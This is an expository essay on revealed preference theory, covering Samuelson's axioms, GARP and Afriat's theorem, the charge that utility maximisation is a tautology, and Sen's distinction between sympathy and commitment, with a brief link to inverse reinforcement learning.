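# Revealed preference, the charge of tautology, and learning human values from behaviour

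## What does it mean for a choice to reveal a preference?

Revealed preference theory is an economic approach to inferring what people prefer from what they choose. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumer demand, and economists have since applied it to many other kinds of decision. If a person takes tea when coffee is also on offer, economists infer that the person prefers tea to coffee. Critics have long objected that if choice defines preference, then by definition people prefer whatever they do. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that people sometimes act from duty, and that a ranking inferred from their choices does not separate duty from taste. Computer scientists face both problems in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm estimates a person's goals from their behaviour.

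### Menus, rankings and numbers

In this literature, a menu is the set of options open to a person on one occasion. At a restaurant, it includes only the dishes that are still available and that the customer can afford. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, write c(A) for the single option a person takes from a menu A, and call c a choice function. The function covers every menu that could be formed from a given set of options, including menus the person never faces, so an observer sees only part of it.

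Suppose the possible drinks are tea, coffee and water. The full set and the three pairs are the four menus that offer a real choice. Ana chooses tea whenever it is on the menu, and coffee when the menu has only coffee and water. Her choices from these four menus are her choice function.

A preference ranking orders the options from most to least preferred and allows ties. Economists usually require it to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z. The options must also be described fully, including the occasion. In an example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, people prefer coffee at seven in the morning with cereal and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the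 lawn, but hardly anyone prefers coffee to beer regardless of the occasion. Ana's three drinks are therefore shorthand for three drinks on one kind of occasion.

Utility comes in as a way of writing the ranking down in numbers. Any numbers will do, provided that an option higher in the ranking gets a higher number and that tied options get the same one. Here are two utility functions for Ana:

| Option | First numbering | Second numbering |
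|---|---|---|
| Tea | 3 | 100 |
| Coffee | 2 | 99 |
| Water | 1 | −50 |

The step from water to coffee is as large as the step from coffee to tea in the first column, but 149 times as large in the second. We can't tell from either column how much more Ana likes coffee than water, because the numbers only show how she ranks the three drinks. Any other numbers that keep the same order would be just as correct, such as 27, 8 and 1, which are the cubes of the first column. Economists call utility that represents only a ranking ordinal utility.

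Completeness and transitivity make the numbering possible. Someone could write her options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and ties on the same line, and then number the lines from the bottom. Completeness ensures that every option has a place on the page, and transitivity ensures that none has to go on two lines. A person who ranked tea above coffee, coffee above water and water above tea would have to give tea a number larger than itself. When options vary continuously, as baskets of goods do, the standard theorem adds a technical condition called continuity. The 3 records that Ana prefers tea, so it would be a mistake to say that she prefers tea because it has more utility.

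Many choice functions fit no ranking. Ben takes tea from the full menu, but coffee when the menu holds only tea and coffee. No single ranking can put tea both above and below coffee. Ben violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that a person who chooses x from a menu that also contains y never chooses y from another menu that contains x. With three drinks there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible choice functions, and only six obey the axiom, one for each ranking of the drinks. Rubinstein and Salant give the general result that, if there are finitely many options and a person picks exactly one from every possible menu, some ranking accounts for all her choices if and only if she satisfies the axiom.

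### From pleasure to purchases

In the late nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, which a person could know by introspection. In the standard account, which Hands (2007) retells in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, introspection then lost its standing as scientific observation, critics attacked the psychology of pleasure, and economists tried to stop relying on it. Vilfredo Pareto, and then John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in 1934, kept the consumer's ranking of options but dropped the quantities of pleasure.

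Samuelson thought the reformers had stopped halfway. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he observed that they no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, but still made assumptions about how much of one good a person would give up for another, and how that rate changes. Introspection is no better a guide to these assumptions. He wrote that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He also held that utility, once discredited as a psychological idea, could explain behaviour only circularly.

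He wanted to start from prices and purchases. A shopper's menu is every basket she can afford, so her spending shows which baskets she passed over. Say a loaf costs £2 and a pint of milk £1, and she spends £10 on four loaves and two pints. She could have bought two loaves and five pints for £9, so economists say she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. Now suppose the prices change to £1 a loaf and £2 a pint. If she buys the second basket for £12 when the first would have cost £8, she has broken the weak axiom. But suppose instead that bread had gone up to £3, milk had stayed at £1, and she had £11 to spend. She could then afford the second basket, at £11, but not the first, at £14, so buying the second would not break the axiom.

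Ten years later, in 1948, Samuelson wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided there is a consistent pattern to reveal. The paper took up a proof by Ian Little of Oxford, who had shown that for two goods, given enough well-chosen combinations of prices and purchases, an observer can trace the exact equivalent of an indifference curve, the line that joins baskets a person likes equally well. Samuelson supplied a second proof. Economists could now use the old indifference curves again, this time basing them on records of what people bought.

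The weak axiom compares two options at a time, so a person can satisfy it and still choose in a cycle: tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. Offering her all three drinks at once would expose the cycle, since whichever she took, she would already have turned it down in one of the pairs. But a consumer's budget contains a great many baskets, and she may never have to choose among only the three in a cycle. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with the strong axiom, which covers chains of choices: if purchases reveal a preference for x over y, no chain of other purchases may lead back from y to x. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* reports that he showed a ranking can account for a consumer's demand exactly when the demand meets this condition. A further continuity condition then guarantees a utility function. The strong axiom adds only transitivity to the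 weak one, and with just two goods, any purchases that satisfy the weak axiom also satisfy the strong one. *Transitivity of preferences* credits Rose with the first formal statement of this result, in 1958.

The attempt to do without utility led to a theory equivalent to it. *Probabilising the consumer* notes that Samuelson accepted this result in 1950, agreeing that theorists can use either a utility function or a map of revealed preferences for a consumer who obeys the strong axiom. Historians disagree about how this affected his original purpose. Wong, in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that Samuelson's successive papers are consistent with one another. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, examined Samuelson's work as a doctoral student at Harvard and concludes that the usual picture of a young man out to free economics from utility is misleading,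 because Samuelson was advocating ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. The first page of the 1938 article does read like an attack on the whole concept of utility, but if Moscati's dating is right, the attack was over within months of the article's publication. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, treats revealed preference as a broad programme containing several theories, which is probably the safest way to use the term.

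### Definition, evidence or shorthand

The claim that choice reveals preference can mean at least three things, and much of the later argument comes from people switching between them.

Some people define preference as choice, so that preferring tea to coffee just means choosing tea when coffee is available. By this definition, nobody can choose what she does not prefer, and a woman who reaches for the sugar and gets the salt by mistake prefers salt in her coffee. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, points out that the definition also implies that someone who chooses x on Monday and y on Tuesday has reversed her preference as well as her choice, which would normally be an open question.

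Others treat choice as evidence of preference. They take a preference to be a state of mind that, together with the person's beliefs, causes her to choose, so an observer can infer the preference from the choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* defends this view. On this view, people can have preferences about things nobody gets to choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico, and their choices can mislead an observer about what they prefer. Rubinstein and Salant give three conditions for the inference to work: the person sees the same options that the observer sees, her choices fit some ranking, and that ranking is the one in her head. To illustrate how the first condition can fail, they describe a man who receives the files of two job candidates, stacked alphabetically, and picks candidate A. The observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, but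 he never looked inside the files and just likes whatever is on top of a pile.

On the most modest reading, a ranking is shorthand for a table of choices and implies nothing about minds. Osmani describes revealed preference theory in roughly these terms, with choice as the starting concept and the ranking as its formal representation. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and if a person's choices obey the weak axiom, a single ordered list of the ten options reproduces all 1,013 choices. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a robot that takes in a menu and puts out an option. Calling its behaviour consistent with a ranking would mean only that its choices do not depend on how one splits up the task. A robot that picks a from the menu {a, b, c} but b from {a, b} lacks this property. If it first rejects c and then chooses between the other two, it ends up with b instead of a.

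The definition and the shorthand are easy to confuse because neither refers to the person's mental states. But the definition is a strong claim about what preference is, while someone who uses the ranking as shorthand can let psychologists use the word differently. On either view, "she took the tea because she prefers it" only repeats that she chose the tea and doesn't explain why. If preference is a mental state, the sentence offers a real explanation, which may be false.

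Most of what people want from revealed preference needs the evidential reading, especially when they want to know what would be good for someone. That reading requires an assumption about how a mind turns preferences into choices. Rubinstein and Salant show how much this assumption matters with a traveller who chooses among resorts in two steps. She first eliminates any resort if another on the menu has more stars and a lower price, then applies some more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose resort B beats C on stars and price, and her rule picks A over B and C over A. Offered A and C, she takes C. Offered all three, she eliminates C because of B and then takes A. She has broken the weak axiom, so an observer who assumes a single ranking has to call her inconsistent, but one who knows the two-step procedure can infer that B eliminated C. Under this procedure, that is the only way adding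 B could move her from C to A when she did not choose B.

### Utility is not welfare

In the ordinal sense, utility is an index of how a person ranks her options, whereas welfare is how well her life goes. The early economists and the utilitarian philosophers before them used "utility" for both. The modern definition kept the word but dropped the reference to pleasure, which helps explain why people shift between the two meanings when they argue.

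Most nights at midnight, Clara starts another episode when she could go to sleep. Saying that her choices reveal a preference for the episode, and that the episode therefore has the higher utility, only restates what she does. Adding that people maximise utility doesn't show that the episode is better for her than sleep, or that a friend who hid the remote control would make her worse off. Those conclusions need a further premise, that she ranks her evenings by what is good for her. That may be true, but her choices would look exactly the same if she were tired, hooked, or bad at judging how she will feel at seven the next morning.

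We cannot establish that a ranking of options is a guide to someone's welfare by testing whether their choices are consistent. Rubinstein and Salant describe an extreme case, a man whose happiness can be measured exactly and who always chooses the option that makes him least happy, perhaps because of a mental fault or because he follows a rule of thumb unrelated to what he wants. His choices satisfy the weak axiom perfectly, and a utility function describes them without error, but it ranks his options from the one that makes him least happy to the one that makes him happiest.

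The same gap appears in judgements about groups. Economists call an outcome inefficient, in Pareto's sense, if some other outcome would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Rubinstein and Salant test this idea on a small game, much like one in which two friends must each choose between two cafés without talking first. Both would most like to meet at the first café, then to meet at the second, and least of all to miss each other. One friend's choices can show that she would rather join the other at the first café than sit alone in the second, and would rather join him at the second than sit alone in the first. Her choices cannot show that she prefers meeting at the first to meeting at the second, because she does not control where he goes. Yet an economist relies on that preference when he calls it inefficient for the two friends to keep meeting at the second café.

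## Does the definition make every action utility-maximising?

The best-known version of this charge comes from a lecture that Sen gave at Oxford in October 1976. Economic models had long assumed that people pursue only their own interests. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, suggested that this assumption rested partly on definition rather than evidence, because an economist can define a person's interests so broadly that everything she does furthers them.

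Revealed preference theory defines a person's utility by her choices. If a woman takes x when she could have had y, x gets the higher utility, so an observer who knows only that she took x can say that she maximised her own utility. Sen remarks that anyone who chooses consistently will appear to do this, whether "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". He calls the approach definitional egoism.

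Sen allows one exception. If the woman takes x and rejects y, and then promptly does the opposite, the observer can't fit a utility function to her choices and has to conclude that she is inconsistent or that her preferences are changing. So the charge is that any consistent pattern of choice counts as maximising utility, whatever the motive, which is narrower than the claim that people maximise utility whatever they do. How much Sen concedes here depends on how hard it is to be inconsistent.

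Sen also thought that the approach presumes too little, because choices are not the only evidence of people's preferences and welfare. He thought it presumes too much as well, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

### Butler on self-love

Sen pointed out that the idea is much older than revealed preference theory. The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler argued against it in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, published in 1726. His opponents, among whom he counted the Epicureans and Thomas Hobbes, explained all human action by self-love. They could reason that all of a man's wants are his own, and so is the pleasure he gets from satisfying them. Butler accepts both points and agrees that, if this is what self-love means, "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love".

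Butler objects that people do not use the word this way, and that if they did, they would need new words for the difference between a man who coolly calculates his own advantage and one who knowingly ruins himself to take revenge on an enemy or save a friend. Both are gratifying an inclination of their own, but they have nothing else in common. As a compromise, Butler suggests in his preface that anyone who insists on calling both selfish can keep the distinction by calling the first kind "cool" or "settled" selfishness and the second "passionate" or "sensual" selfishness.

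An opponent might reply that the man who saves his friend does it for the pleasure of helping. Butler answers that this pleasure depends on an earlier desire. If we had no appetite for food, eating it would give us no more delight than swallowing a stone, and if we did not already care about a friend, helping him would give us none. The argument is not conclusive, because the opponent could say that food pleases us because it suits the human body, and that we learn to want it because it pleases us, so the pleasure comes before the desire. But the opponent then has to defend a claim about psychology, which could be false, and can no longer rely on the fact that the man's desires are his own.

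Butler also admits that in countless cases people cannot tell how far an action, even their own, comes from self-love and how far from some particular passion. He still thinks the two motives are distinct. An economist who looks only at choices has less evidence about motives than the person who makes them, and the definition of utility doesn't require him to tell the motives apart.

### When the definition cannot fail

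Suppose a nurse works on Christmas Day so that a colleague can be at home with his children. If we assign 1 to working and 0 to staying at home, she has maximised utility. If she had stayed at home, we would have swapped the numbers. Because we assign the numbers after seeing the choice, we can describe any single choice as maximising utility, even one made by tossing a coin.

However many choices we observe, some ranking will fit them all if the menus have no options in common. Suppose a cinema shows two new films every week for ten weeks and never brings one back. A visitor who sees one film a week can go through the season in 1,024 ways. In every case, her choices maximise utility if we assign 1 to each film she saw and 0 to each film she missed.

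A constant utility function fits any choices, even from repeated menus. If we require only that no option on the menu has a higher number than the one the person took, we can give every option the number 7. Whatever she takes is then among the best on the menu, because all the options are tied. Even Ben, who took tea from the full menu of drinks but coffee when he could have only tea or coffee, counts as maximising utility. Similarly, in inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Theorists therefore need a condition that excludes the constant function. With small menus, they can require the chosen option to have a strictly higher number than the rest. For shoppers, they usually assume that some slightly different basket would always be better, which economists call local non-satiation.

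Another way to make failure impossible is to describe the options in more detail. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, imagine a man who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who ignores the weather sees him choose stew over salad and then salad over stew. If the observer treats "stew in cold weather" and "stew in hot weather" as different options, the choices no longer conflict. This is a sensible correction, but the method has no rule for when to stop adding detail. If the observer adds the date to every description, no option occurs twice, so any sequence of meals fits some utility function.

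The observer can get the same result by letting the man's tastes change instead of redescribing the options. He might give stew the number 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. He would give the same numbers to "stew on Monday" and "stew on Tuesday" if he put the date into the option, so the two methods differ only in how he labels the numbers. Either way, he can't use Monday's choice to predict Tuesday's. If he instead thinks the man's choice depends on the weather, he can predict what the man will eat on the next cold day, and that prediction could be wrong.

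### Purchases that no ranking explains

Economists can avoid all these constructions by fixing the descriptions and tastes in advance and assuming that a shopper is never satiated. Just two purchases can then be inconsistent with maximising utility. Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and Dina buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear.

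| Basket | Cost at Monday's prices | Cost at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's: 1 apple, 2 pears | £5 | £4 |
| Tuesday's: 2 apples, 1 pear | £4 | £5 |

On Monday, Dina spent £5 when she could have bought Tuesday's basket for £4 and used the other pound to make it a little better. If she was choosing the basket with the highest utility, Monday's basket must have strictly higher utility than Tuesday's. The same reasoning on Tuesday gives Tuesday's basket the higher utility. No utility function can meet both conditions, so Dina has broken the weak axiom. She has also wasted money, because if she had bought each basket on the other day, she would have had the same three apples and three pears for £8, not £10.

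With three goods, a shopper can also violate the strong axiom while satisfying the weak one. Emil buys bread, cheese and olives, which cost £2, £1 and £2 respectively on Monday; £2, £2 and £1 on Tuesday; and £1, £2 and £2 on Wednesday.

| Basket (bread, cheese, olives) | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday | Cost on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's: 2, 1, 0 | £5 | £6 | £4 |
| Tuesday's: 0, 2, 1 | £4 | £5 | £6 |
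| Wednesday's: 1, 0, 2 | £6 | £4 | £5 |

Emil spends £5 a day. On Monday he passed over Tuesday's basket, which cost £4 that day. On Tuesday he passed over Wednesday's basket, and on Wednesday he passed over Monday's, so his choices form a cycle. No two of the purchases conflict, because in each pair of days he could afford the other day's basket on only one of them.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, covers both shoppers. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) calls a revealed preference strict if the rejected basket cost less than the one bought. If purchases reveal a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, GARP requires that no purchase of y directly reveals a strict preference for y over x.

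GARP is more lenient than the strong axiom because it allows ties. Suppose apples and pears both cost £1 all week, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears one day, and two apples and one pear the next. Each basket cost £3, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference. She breaks the weak axiom but passes GARP, since she may like the baskets equally well.

Sydney Afriat proved the theorem that makes this a test of utility maximisation in 1967. In Hal Varian's 1982 version, described in *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001), a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the shopper could have been maximising a utility function that is continuous, concave, locally non-satiated and weakly monotonic. Concave means, roughly, that she likes a mixture of two baskets at least as well as the worse of them, and that extra goods add less and less utility. Weakly monotonic means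 that more goods never lower utility. A constant function fails the non-satiation condition, so it no longer counts.

The proof turns the question into a list of inequalities. Write p_t for the prices on occasion t, x_t for the basket bought, and p_t·x for what a basket x would have cost. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when we can find a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

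u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the basket bought on occasion t, and λ_t is roughly the utility an extra pound would have given the shopper then. If Monday is occasion 1 and Tuesday is occasion 2, Dina's inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

When the inequalities have a solution, we can use it to build a utility function. The utility of any basket x is the smallest value of u_t + λ_t (p_t·x − p_t·x_t) across all occasions t. A basket that cost no more than x_t on occasion t then has a utility of at most u_t, and the inequalities ensure that x_t itself has a utility of exactly u_t. So on every occasion, no basket the shopper could afford had a higher utility than the one she bought. I omit the hard part of the proof, which is showing that GARP guarantees a solution.

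Afriat's theorem also shows that no finite record of purchases at fixed prices can count against the standard assumptions that utility is continuous and concave. If some locally non-satiated utility function fits the purchases, then a continuous and concave one does too.

A single violation is enough to fail GARP, so economists often report how badly a shopper failed. Afriat's efficiency index measures this by shrinking her budgets before checking which baskets she passed over. If we cut Dina's budget to 80 per cent of her spending, or £4, the other day's basket costs exactly that much, and the strict preferences disappear. Her index is 0.8, whereas a shopper with no violations scores 1.

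### How easy is the test to pass?

Passing GARP means little if the shopper could hardly have failed. Suppose Dina has £5 on Monday, as before, but £10 on Tuesday, when she can afford everything she could afford on Monday. If she spends the whole £10, her Tuesday basket would have cost at least £5 at Monday's prices. Her Monday purchase therefore cannot reveal a strict preference for Monday's basket over Tuesday's, so she passes whatever she buys.

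Two purchases can conflict only if their budget lines cross, so that each budget can afford some baskets the other can't. Budget lines cross less often than one might expect in annual household data. Andreoni and colleagues cite Blundell, Browning and Crawford's warning that GARP may be a weak test of such data, because incomes grow over time while relative prices stay fairly stable.

Even when the budget lines cross, a shopper's choices can easily satisfy GARP. Suppose Dina again has £5 each day, the shop sells fractions of a fruit, and she picks a point on each budget line at random. There is a one in three chance that she could have bought her Monday basket on Tuesday with money to spare, and the same chance that she could have bought her Tuesday basket on Monday with money to spare. She violates GARP only if both happen, which is one time in nine, so a shopper with no preferences would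 pass the test eight times out of nine.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, made random choice of this kind the standard benchmark. He measures a test's power as the probability that a random chooser fails it, so the power of Dina's two budgets is one ninth. The benchmark can mislead, because people who don't maximise utility may not choose at random. If they all buy baskets far from where the budget lines cross, they will pass a test that random choosers would often fail. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also simulate shoppers by sampling real people's choices, and calculate how far the budgets would have to move before a set of choices with no violations showed one.

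Beatty and Crawford (2010) say in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand* that a high pass rate could be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". To tell which, they use a measure from Reinhard Selten, the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. At the cinema with new films every week, every possible pattern of choices passes, and so does everyone, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If every shopper passed on Dina's two budgets, the score would be only 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large survey of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change how well economic theory seems to perform.

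More recent papers set a higher standard of evidence for calling a consumer rational. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly until the data show that she comes close to maximising utility. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases an analyst needs to detect a departure of a given size. They compare ten consistent shopping trips to a ten-question multiple-choice exam, which a student might pass by guessing. They assume that a small change in prices or income never causes a large jump in purchases, and that the analyst knows the limit on such jumps. Under these assumptions, enough observations at randomly drawn prices let the analyst infer a shopper's behaviour between the observed points too. They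 present these mainly as results about what is possible in principle, since the limit is hard to know in practice.

### Circular, or only hard to test?

Samuelson had seen the problem himself. He wrote that economists explain behaviour by preferences, "which are in turn defined only by behavior", but he insisted that the theory "is not in a technical sense meaningless", because observations could refute it under ideal conditions. Sen agrees, and says that the requirement of consistency rules out a surprising amount, but he doubts whether anyone can arrange the ideal conditions. People like variety, so a man who eats fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday has not contradicted himself, and an observer may have to treat a whole week of dinners as one choice. But the longer the observer watches, the harder it becomes to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. In 1977, Sen knew of very few systematic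 tests of everyday choices. Experimenters have since asked people to choose under many different budgets in one sitting, which leaves little time for tastes to change, and some of their subjects have chosen inconsistently.

Lawrence Boland claimed in 1981 that nobody can refute the statement that every decision-maker maximises something, because there are infinitely many things a person might maximise. Dasgupta and colleagues reply with a statement of the same form: everyone raised outside a clinic breathed some air pollutant in their first year that makes all who breathe it at that age completely bald by twenty-five. One such person who still has hair at thirty refutes it, however many pollutants there are. Likewise, one violation of the weak axiom rules out every ranking, so an observer doesn't have to check them one by one.

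Dasgupta and colleagues still conclude that nobody can refute the maximisation hypothesis on its own. The observer always tests it together with an assumption about how the person sees the options, and can blame any failure on that assumption. They add that scientists face much the same difficulty with any hypothesis, since every test relies on background assumptions. I think this weakens their conclusion considerably.

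 An economist who settles the descriptions before looking at the choices, and keeps to them afterwards, takes a real risk of being wrong.

Alan Sweezy complained that Irving Fisher's sentence "Each individual acts as he desires" reduces to "each individual acts as he acts", since we discover the desires only through the actions. The economist Murray Rothbard replied in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that this is not circular. He argued that people, unlike stones and planets, act for purposes, and that we know this from what it is to act, before we look at any particular action. Since we already know that some desire lies behind every action, we can use a man's actions to work out which desires he has. If he spends an hour at a concert and not at the cinema, we can infer that he preferred the concert.

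Rothbard is right that this argument isn't circular, because he doesn't infer the general claim from the particular desires. But he protects it from refutation in two ways. He counts only purposeful behaviour as action, so a sneeze is no counterexample. He also rejects Samuelson's assumption that preferences stay constant. He says a person is consistent if their ranking is transitive at any one moment, and that having a different ranking the next day isn't irrational. Each action then reveals part of a ranking at one moment, and no later action can conflict with it. Rothbard accepts this, since he thinks economics deduces its laws from axioms already known to be true. Even so, Butler's two men who ruin themselves also had purposes, so knowing that a man had a purpose doesn't tell us whether that purpose was his own good.

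Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who think the theory of rational behaviour unfalsifiable, some who think it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who think it plainly false. They may have different claims in mind. The claim that every act maximises some utility function is empty if the speaker may choose the function afterwards, treat the same option on different dates as different options, or let tastes change. A testable claim is that one ranking, over options described in advance, accounts for everything a never-satiated shopper buys during a given period. Dina's two purchases would refute it. Neither claim implies that people are selfish. A woman who gives away half her income every month, however much hardship this causes her, can still satisfy GARP.

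## Why did Sen separate commitment from preference?

Suppose Farah and George each give away half their income every month, and their bank records are identical. Farah gives because other people's poverty distresses her, and giving relieves it. George feels no better for giving, but he thinks that people as well off as he is owe something to the poor. One utility function fits both sets of payments. In *Rational Fools*, Sen calls motives like Farah's sympathy and motives like George's commitment. He argues that economists can account for sympathy fairly easily, but that commitment breaks the link they had assumed between what a person chooses and what is good for her.

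*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) notes that Sen chose Edgeworth as a clear exponent of the assumption that people act only from self-interest. Edgeworth had based economics on this premise in 1881. He didn't believe it was true of people in general, but he thought it was close enough to the truth in war and trade, and he defended it by attacking the idea that people act for the greatest total happiness. Sen replies that people who don't act for everybody may still act for more than themselves. Many commitments are to families, friends, neighbourhoods and social classes. Sen therefore denies that rejecting egoism as an account of motivation makes human beings "excessively noble".

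### Torture and two apples

Sen uses the example of torture to distinguish sympathy from commitment. If you learn that a government tortures its prisoners and the knowledge makes you ill, you feel sympathy. If the knowledge leaves you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Someone who wanted only to end her own distress could switch off the news, but that wouldn't help someone who wanted the torture to stop.

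In everyday English, "sympathy" covers both people, and Sen claimed no great merit for his choice of words. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, shows that even Sen's narrower sense covers two things. One, which Peacock calls contemplative sympathy, is illustrated by a grandmother who is better off for hearing that her grandson has passed his exams, though she has done nothing. The grandson must really be better off, because Sen defines sympathy as a relation between two people's welfare. If the news is false, she is just as happy, but her happiness doesn't count as sympathy in Sen's sense.

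According to Peacock, a person acts from active sympathy in Sen's sense if her action makes both her and someone else better off, and she would not have taken it without the prospect of her own gain. Suppose Farah thinks a donation has an even chance of finding a family a home, and that she would gain 10 units of welfare if it did. Her expected gain is 5 units. If giving would reduce her welfare by 7 units, she will not donate from sympathy alone. This is why Sen calls action from sympathy egoistic, although Peacock finds that he describes such people as pursuing or improving their own welfare and never requires them to maximise it.

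Sen also tells a story about two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the smaller one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since he got that apple.

A little arithmetic shows what is wrong with B's reply. Suppose a large apple gives either boy 3 units of pleasure and a small one gives 2, and A gains s units of welfare for each unit of pleasure B gets. (These numbers measure welfare, unlike ordinal utility.) A's welfare is then 2 + 3s if he has the small apple and 3 + 2s if he has the large one. The small apple is better for him only if s is greater than 1, which means that B's pleasure adds more to A's welfare than A's own pleasure does. In that case, B did A a favour by grabbing the large apple, and A should be pleased. Because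 A is angry instead, Sen concludes that he would probably have taken the small apple out of commitment.

Peacock's *Sen's Apples* treats this as commitment to a social norm, here a rule of manners about who takes the better share. Such a rule can also make a person's choice depend on what else is in the bowl, as with the dinner guest in a later example of Sen's who won't take the last apple. Peacock also discusses the philosopher and economist Geoffrey Brennan, who doubts that the story demonstrates commitment. His doubt is reasonable because A never chooses an apple. A may have offered B the choice in the hope that B's good manners would leave him the large one, and then lied about what he would have done. Even so, we learn more about A's motives from his complaint than we would have from his choice. If he had taken the small apple without comment, an observer could have attributed it to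 sympathy, manners or a taste for small apples.

### How commitment separates choice from welfare

Sen first defines commitment narrowly, as a person's choice of an act that he believes will leave him with less welfare than another available act. The word "believes" excludes mistakes. A man who loses his savings on a bad investment has lowered his welfare, but not out of commitment.

This definition leaves out people whose duty happens to coincide with their advantage. Suppose the nurse who works on Christmas Day so that a colleague can be at home gets triple pay, which makes working the best option for her. Under Sen's wider definition, she acts from commitment if she would still have worked in at least one situation where staying at home was better for her, such as on ordinary pay. This condition is easy to meet, since a nurse who would give up £5 to keep her word, but not £50, meets it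 just as one who would give up a month's wages does.

Now suppose that she gets only ordinary pay. Taking everything into account, including her pleasure at her colleague's happiness, staying at home would give her 10 units of welfare and working would give her 6, but she works. An economist who takes her choice as a sign of her welfare will conclude that a manager who cancelled her shift would make her worse off, when she would gain 4 units. If she felt more sympathy for her colleague, so that working gave her 12 units, the economist would be right. He can account for sympathy by including other people's happiness among the things that affect her welfare. But when she acts from commitment, the option she chooses may not be the best one for her.

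*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, a draft chapter on Sen and the economics of addiction, points out that this conclusion follows from Sen's definition of commitment. If people ever act from commitment, what they choose can differ from what is best for their own welfare. Whether people do act this way is an empirical question. Sen expected commitment to matter little in most everyday shopping, apart from cases such as a boycott, and much more when people vote, pay for public goods, or work for an employer who can't watch them all day. Later experimenters have tested how people behave when giving to others or following a rule costs them money.

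### Prisoners who act on a ranking they do not have

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, four years before *Rational Fools*, Sen (1973) used the prisoner's dilemma to attack the inference from choice to preference. In this game, the police question two suspects, Hana and Igor, in separate rooms, and each must decide whether to confess without knowing what the other will do. Their possible sentences are as follows.

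| | Igor stays silent | Igor confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Hana stays silent** | 2 years each | Hana 20 years, Igor goes free |
| **Hana confesses** | Hana goes free, Igor 20 years | 10 years each |

If Hana and Igor each really care only about their own sentence, each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If Igor stays silent, Hana goes free by confessing instead of serving 2 years, and if he confesses, she serves 10 years instead of 20. The same reasoning applies to Igor, so they both confess and serve 10 years each, although they would have served only 2 each if both had stayed silent.

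Suppose instead that they follow a rule against letting a partner down, whatever the consequences for themselves. Both stay silent and serve 2 years. They act as if they had more cooperative rankings, and the outcome is better by their real rankings. In work from the same years, Sen described two such cooperative rankings, shown here for Hana next to her real one.

| Hana's ranking | Best | Next best | Next worst | Worst |
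|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Only Hana confesses | Both silent | Both confess | Only Igor confesses |
| Assurance | Both silent | Only Hana confesses | Both confess | Only Igor confesses |
| Other-regarding | Both silent | Only Igor confesses | Only Hana confesses | Both confess |

If Hana acts on the assurance ranking, she stays silent as long as she trusts Igor to do the same, but if she acts on the other-regarding ranking, she stays silent whatever he does. When both act on the other-regarding ranking, each serves eight years less than if both had acted on their real rankings. Either could still do better by going back to the real ranking while the other stayed silent, so self-interest alone gives Hana no reason to keep to the rule.

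An observer who knows only the sentences and Hana's choice will get her preferences wrong. If she expected Igor to stay silent, her own silence seems to reveal that she prefers two years in prison to going free. If she expected him to confess, it seems to reveal that she prefers 20 years to 10. Neither is true. The observer has inferred the ranking she acted on, but she would use a different one to judge how things turned out for her. Testing her choices for consistency would not expose the mistake, because the ranking she acts on is complete and transitive, and she may follow it consistently for years.

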